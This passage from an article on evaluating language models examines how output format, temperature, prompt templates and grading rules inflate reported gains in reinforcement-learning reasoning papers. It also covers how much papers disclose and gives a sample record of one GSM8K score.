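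Chandak and colleagues attribute the low baselines to output format, answer parsing, temperature, length limits and the absence of worked examples. *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a secondhand summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, covers the alleged faults paper by paper. According to this summary, the untrained model in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* failed to follow the answer format that the GSM8K test required. With a boxed answer, it scored higher than the trained model. Baobao Algorithm Notes also attributes the low baseline in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* to format and the lack of examples.

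The alleged fault was temperature in both VeriFree, which trains models without a program to check answers, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. VeriFree's developers tested at temperature 0, against the advice in Qwen3's documentation. For the remaining paper, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the summary reports only that the baseline was too low, perhaps because the settings differed. The summary appears to misstate the temperature used in the one-example paper. It gives a value such as 0.1 as a possibility, but Wang and colleagues state that they used 0 on MATH-500.

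Some of the official scores are imperfect baselines because Qwen's developers put worked examples in their prompts and several of the criticized papers didn't. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully fair, but argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with examples, which requires no training.

The closest thing to a reply is in the revised papers. In the NeurIPS version of the one-example paper, Wang and colleagues add to the abstract that 8.6 points of their 37.6-point improvement go beyond format correction, which leaves 29.0 points attributed to format. They also found that format explained a similarly large part of the gain from training on a full dataset, so the format effect weakens their claim about the size of the gain more than their finding that one example works about as well as many.

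Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and kept the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. In the abstract, they now warn that such gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability, and they recommend testing new methods on other model families, since random rewards often did not improve Llama or OLMo models. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, an outside review of the paper, concludes that correct baselines account for some but not all of the claimed gain. This is consistent with the table above, where a 6.5-point gain from random rewards remains.

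### Where published and independent scores agree

Separate groups can also get similar scores for the same model. Two other papers on reinforcement learning, SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero, report 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These scores and the 64.3% from Hochlehnert and colleagues are within 1.2 points of each other, and the 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards* is the outlier.

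Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores on mathematics tests with scores from their own runs. Five agreed within two points. The closest match was on MATH, where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia had a published score of 91.89% and scored 92.01% in the rerun. The published score was higher in eight cases and lower in six. Most of the larger gaps were on small tests such as AIME and AMC, and some of the published scores came from different ways of combining answers.

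GPQA-Diamond is a test of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Four public evaluation programs use four different prompts for it and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1, but Epoch AI reports in a newsletter post that developers' published scores match those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

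This GPQA result is good evidence that modern reasoning models can tolerate some variation in the protocol. It is weaker evidence about MATH, because a GPQA answer is a single letter, which graders are much less likely to score differently. The test is also too small to detect modest effects. At 77% accuracy, one run on 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so a 3-point effect of the prompt could easily be missed.

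Independent reruns also introduce errors. Epoch AI found that the company hosting an open model was the largest source of error in its tests. Some hosts cut responses off before the length limit or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss didn't reach Amazon Bedrock, which Epoch AI accessed through an intermediary, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Hosts also handled a newly released model worse than established ones, and new models are the ones evaluators most want to test quickly. If a rerun scores far below the published result, it makes sense to check the rerun for errors first.

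### The same settings or the best settings

Evaluators who agree on the questions, software and grader can still disagree about the prompt and temperature. Some use the same prompt and temperature for every model. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method called PAPO, uses greedy decoding for all its main results. The paper argues that a single deterministic answer avoids variation from sampling and makes comparisons between methods cleaner.

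Running models under identical settings shows which one does better in a particular system, which a company with one prompt and one decoding method might want to know. But the result can mislead if read as a ranking of ability, because no setting is neutral. Greedy decoding, for example, suits some models well but sends some reasoning models into repetition loops. Pape and colleagues admit that it isn't the best choice for every model, though this matters less for them because they compare engines running the same model.

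Even when a model is tested with the same settings before and after training, the measured gain can depend on those settings, because training can remove a weakness that only one setting exposes. In Fan's experiment with GRPO, the gain in MATH-500 accuracy was three times as large at temperature 1 as at 0.6, although each comparison used identical settings for both versions of the model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues instead advise tuning the temperature and top-p for each model. This shows how well each model can do when its user knows how to run it. It suits claims that training added a new ability, because when the baseline runs at its best settings, less of the gain can come from making up for poor ones.

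Tuning can distort a comparison when one model's score is the best of more settings than the other's, since the best score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries eleven temperatures that are all equally good, and each average on MATH-500 has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the eleven will be about 0.8 points too high on average. On AIME 2024, averaging ten runs with a standard deviation of 5 points leaves an error of about 1.6 points, so the best of eleven will be around 2.5 points too high. A researcher who tries eleven settings for a new model and one for the baseline gives the new model that advantage. Tuning on separate questions removes this bias.

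Epoch AI describes the same choice for tests in which models use software tools. It recommends using a standard setup to compare models, and using the leading commercial products to find out what the best systems can do. It objects to customizing the setup for each model because developers can keep adjusting it until the test score rises.

A shared protocol also has to specify which settings must match, including the prompt template. *Steepest Paths First* (November 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, tested an untrained model with and without the template that makes it reason at length. Gains from training looked much larger when measured against the untrained model without the template. When the trained and untrained models both used the template and a limit of 16,000 tokens, one training run raised pass@1 by 7.2 points and another by 2.6. Truncated responses also fell from 9.6% to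 at most 1.6%, so part of the gain may come from finishing within the limit.

The safest way to test a training method is to tune the baseline as carefully as the trained model, then also report both models at a shared setting. If the trained model leads by a similar amount in both comparisons, the choice of protocol doesn't matter much. Readers choosing a method need to know if the lead disappears under one protocol. The PAPO paper does something similar by repeating its tests with sampled answers. Average pass@1 across its mathematics benchmarks was 59.08% with PAPO, compared with 50.08% for one standard method, and 59.97% compared with 52.49% for another, so its lead didn't depend on greedy decoding.

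### How much papers disclose

Readers can judge these choices only if the paper states them. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025. They used a language model to help identify 9,018 whose authors had run open text-generating models themselves, and they checked random samples by hand.

Three quarters of these papers linked to code or a project page. Of the other 2,257, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine. The remaining 1,437, about 16% of the total, did neither. This omission is serious because the researchers' measurements show that the engine can change a GSM8K score.

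Of 6,098 links to GitHub repositories, 460 led to repositories that were deleted, empty or contained no source code. Another 1,778 led to repositories that had code but no file listing the software it needs. The remaining 3,860, or 43% of all the papers, had such a file, but these files don't always specify the exact version of each program. The survey covers language-model research in general, so the figures for mathematics papers alone could be better or worse.

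### A record for one GSM8K score

A complete record fits in a short table, like the one below for an imagined repeat of a test by Verma. The entries marked "real" are Verma's conditions and results, and the rest are invented to show how much detail someone else would need.

| Part of the record | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B, long reasoning mode off | Real |
| Model files | Hugging Face revision 4f2c91e, in BF16 | Invented |
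| Questions | GSM8K test set, all 1,319 | Real |
| Dataset copy | OpenAI's copy on Hugging Face, revision 7b03d5a | Invented |
| Prompt | The question, then "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." | Invented |
| Examples and template | No worked examples; the model's own chat template; no system prompt | Invented |
| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0 | Real |
| Engine settings | Prefix caching off; repetition penalty 1.0; up to 64 questions at once | Invented |
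| Hardware | One Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory | Invented |
| Decoding | Greedy, one answer per question | Real |
| Length limit | 1,024 new tokens | Real |
| Extraction | Last boxed answer; a response without a box counts as wrong | Invented |
| Grader | Compares numbers after removing commas, units and currency signs | Invented |
| Score | 93.18%, or 1,229 of 1,319 | Real |
| Truncated responses | 0.2% | Real |
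| Response length | Median of 275 tokens; 95% of responses under 490 | Invented |
| 95% interval | 91.7% to 94.4%, by the Wilson method | Calculated |
| Known exposure | No information on GSM8K questions in the training data | Invented |
| Origin of the score | Run by the paper's authors on October 12, 2026 | Invented |
| Released files | Full prompts, responses, extracted answers and grades | Invented |

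The entry on a score's origin matters most in a table of many models, where it separates the authors' own runs from copied scores. If the rows share a protocol, a paper can give the full record once and list the exceptions. The main table then needs only a short label such as "zero-shot, greedy, our run".

For a closed model, the evaluator can't fill in the rows about files, engine and hardware. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting sent to the provider, and any system fingerprint the provider returns, which is a code that changes when the provider changes its system. The evaluator should also record how many requests failed and whether those questions counted as wrong, because Epoch AI found that such failures can lower a score substantially.

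### What released outputs let others check

A record describes a test, but it doesn't let readers check the grading. For that they need the results for each question, and the more a paper releases, the more they can do:

| Released for each question | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Grade, right or wrong | Run paired tests between models; remove faulty questions; compare scores by subject or difficulty |
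| Extracted answer | Apply another grader; take a vote if there are several samples |
| Full response | Apply another extraction rule; find truncated answers, loops and missing boxes; read the reasoning |
| Full prompt, with all special tokens | Find a missing or doubled token; repeat the run exactly |

Grades for each question take up very little space, and a list of 1,319 ones and zeros per model is enough for a paired test on GSM8K. The same list can be used to recalculate a score without questions later found to be faulty, but regrading against corrected reference answers also requires the model's answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues released their code, prompts and model outputs. Chandak and colleagues ask other researchers to release outputs for each question, along with the trained weights.

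In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four base models of about 7 billion parameters with versions that the group behind SimpleRL-Zoo had trained from them with reinforcement learning. When Lyu scored the responses with extraction programs copied from public code, the trained models' accuracy was an average of 22.5 points higher on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. Lyu then rescored the same responses with one rule that accepts an answer either in a box or in a plain sentence, and the gain fell to 4.0 points. The base models had mostly written sentences such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put the letter in a box. This difference in format accounted for 82% of the original gain, or 77% according to an estimate from two language models that read a sample of the responses.

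The multiple-choice result didn't hold on MATH-500 and GSM8K, where 96% to 97% of responses with a readable answer contained a box both before and after training, and extraction rules that look for the box produced almost no false gain. It also didn't hold for a larger pair of models with 32 billion parameters, where format explained almost none of the improvement. A correction measured on one pair of models or one test therefore can't be applied to another, so each comparison needs its own check of the actual responses.

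Other researchers can't tell from stored responses what the model would have written with a different prompt, temperature or length limit. To find out, they need the weights or access to the same version of the model.
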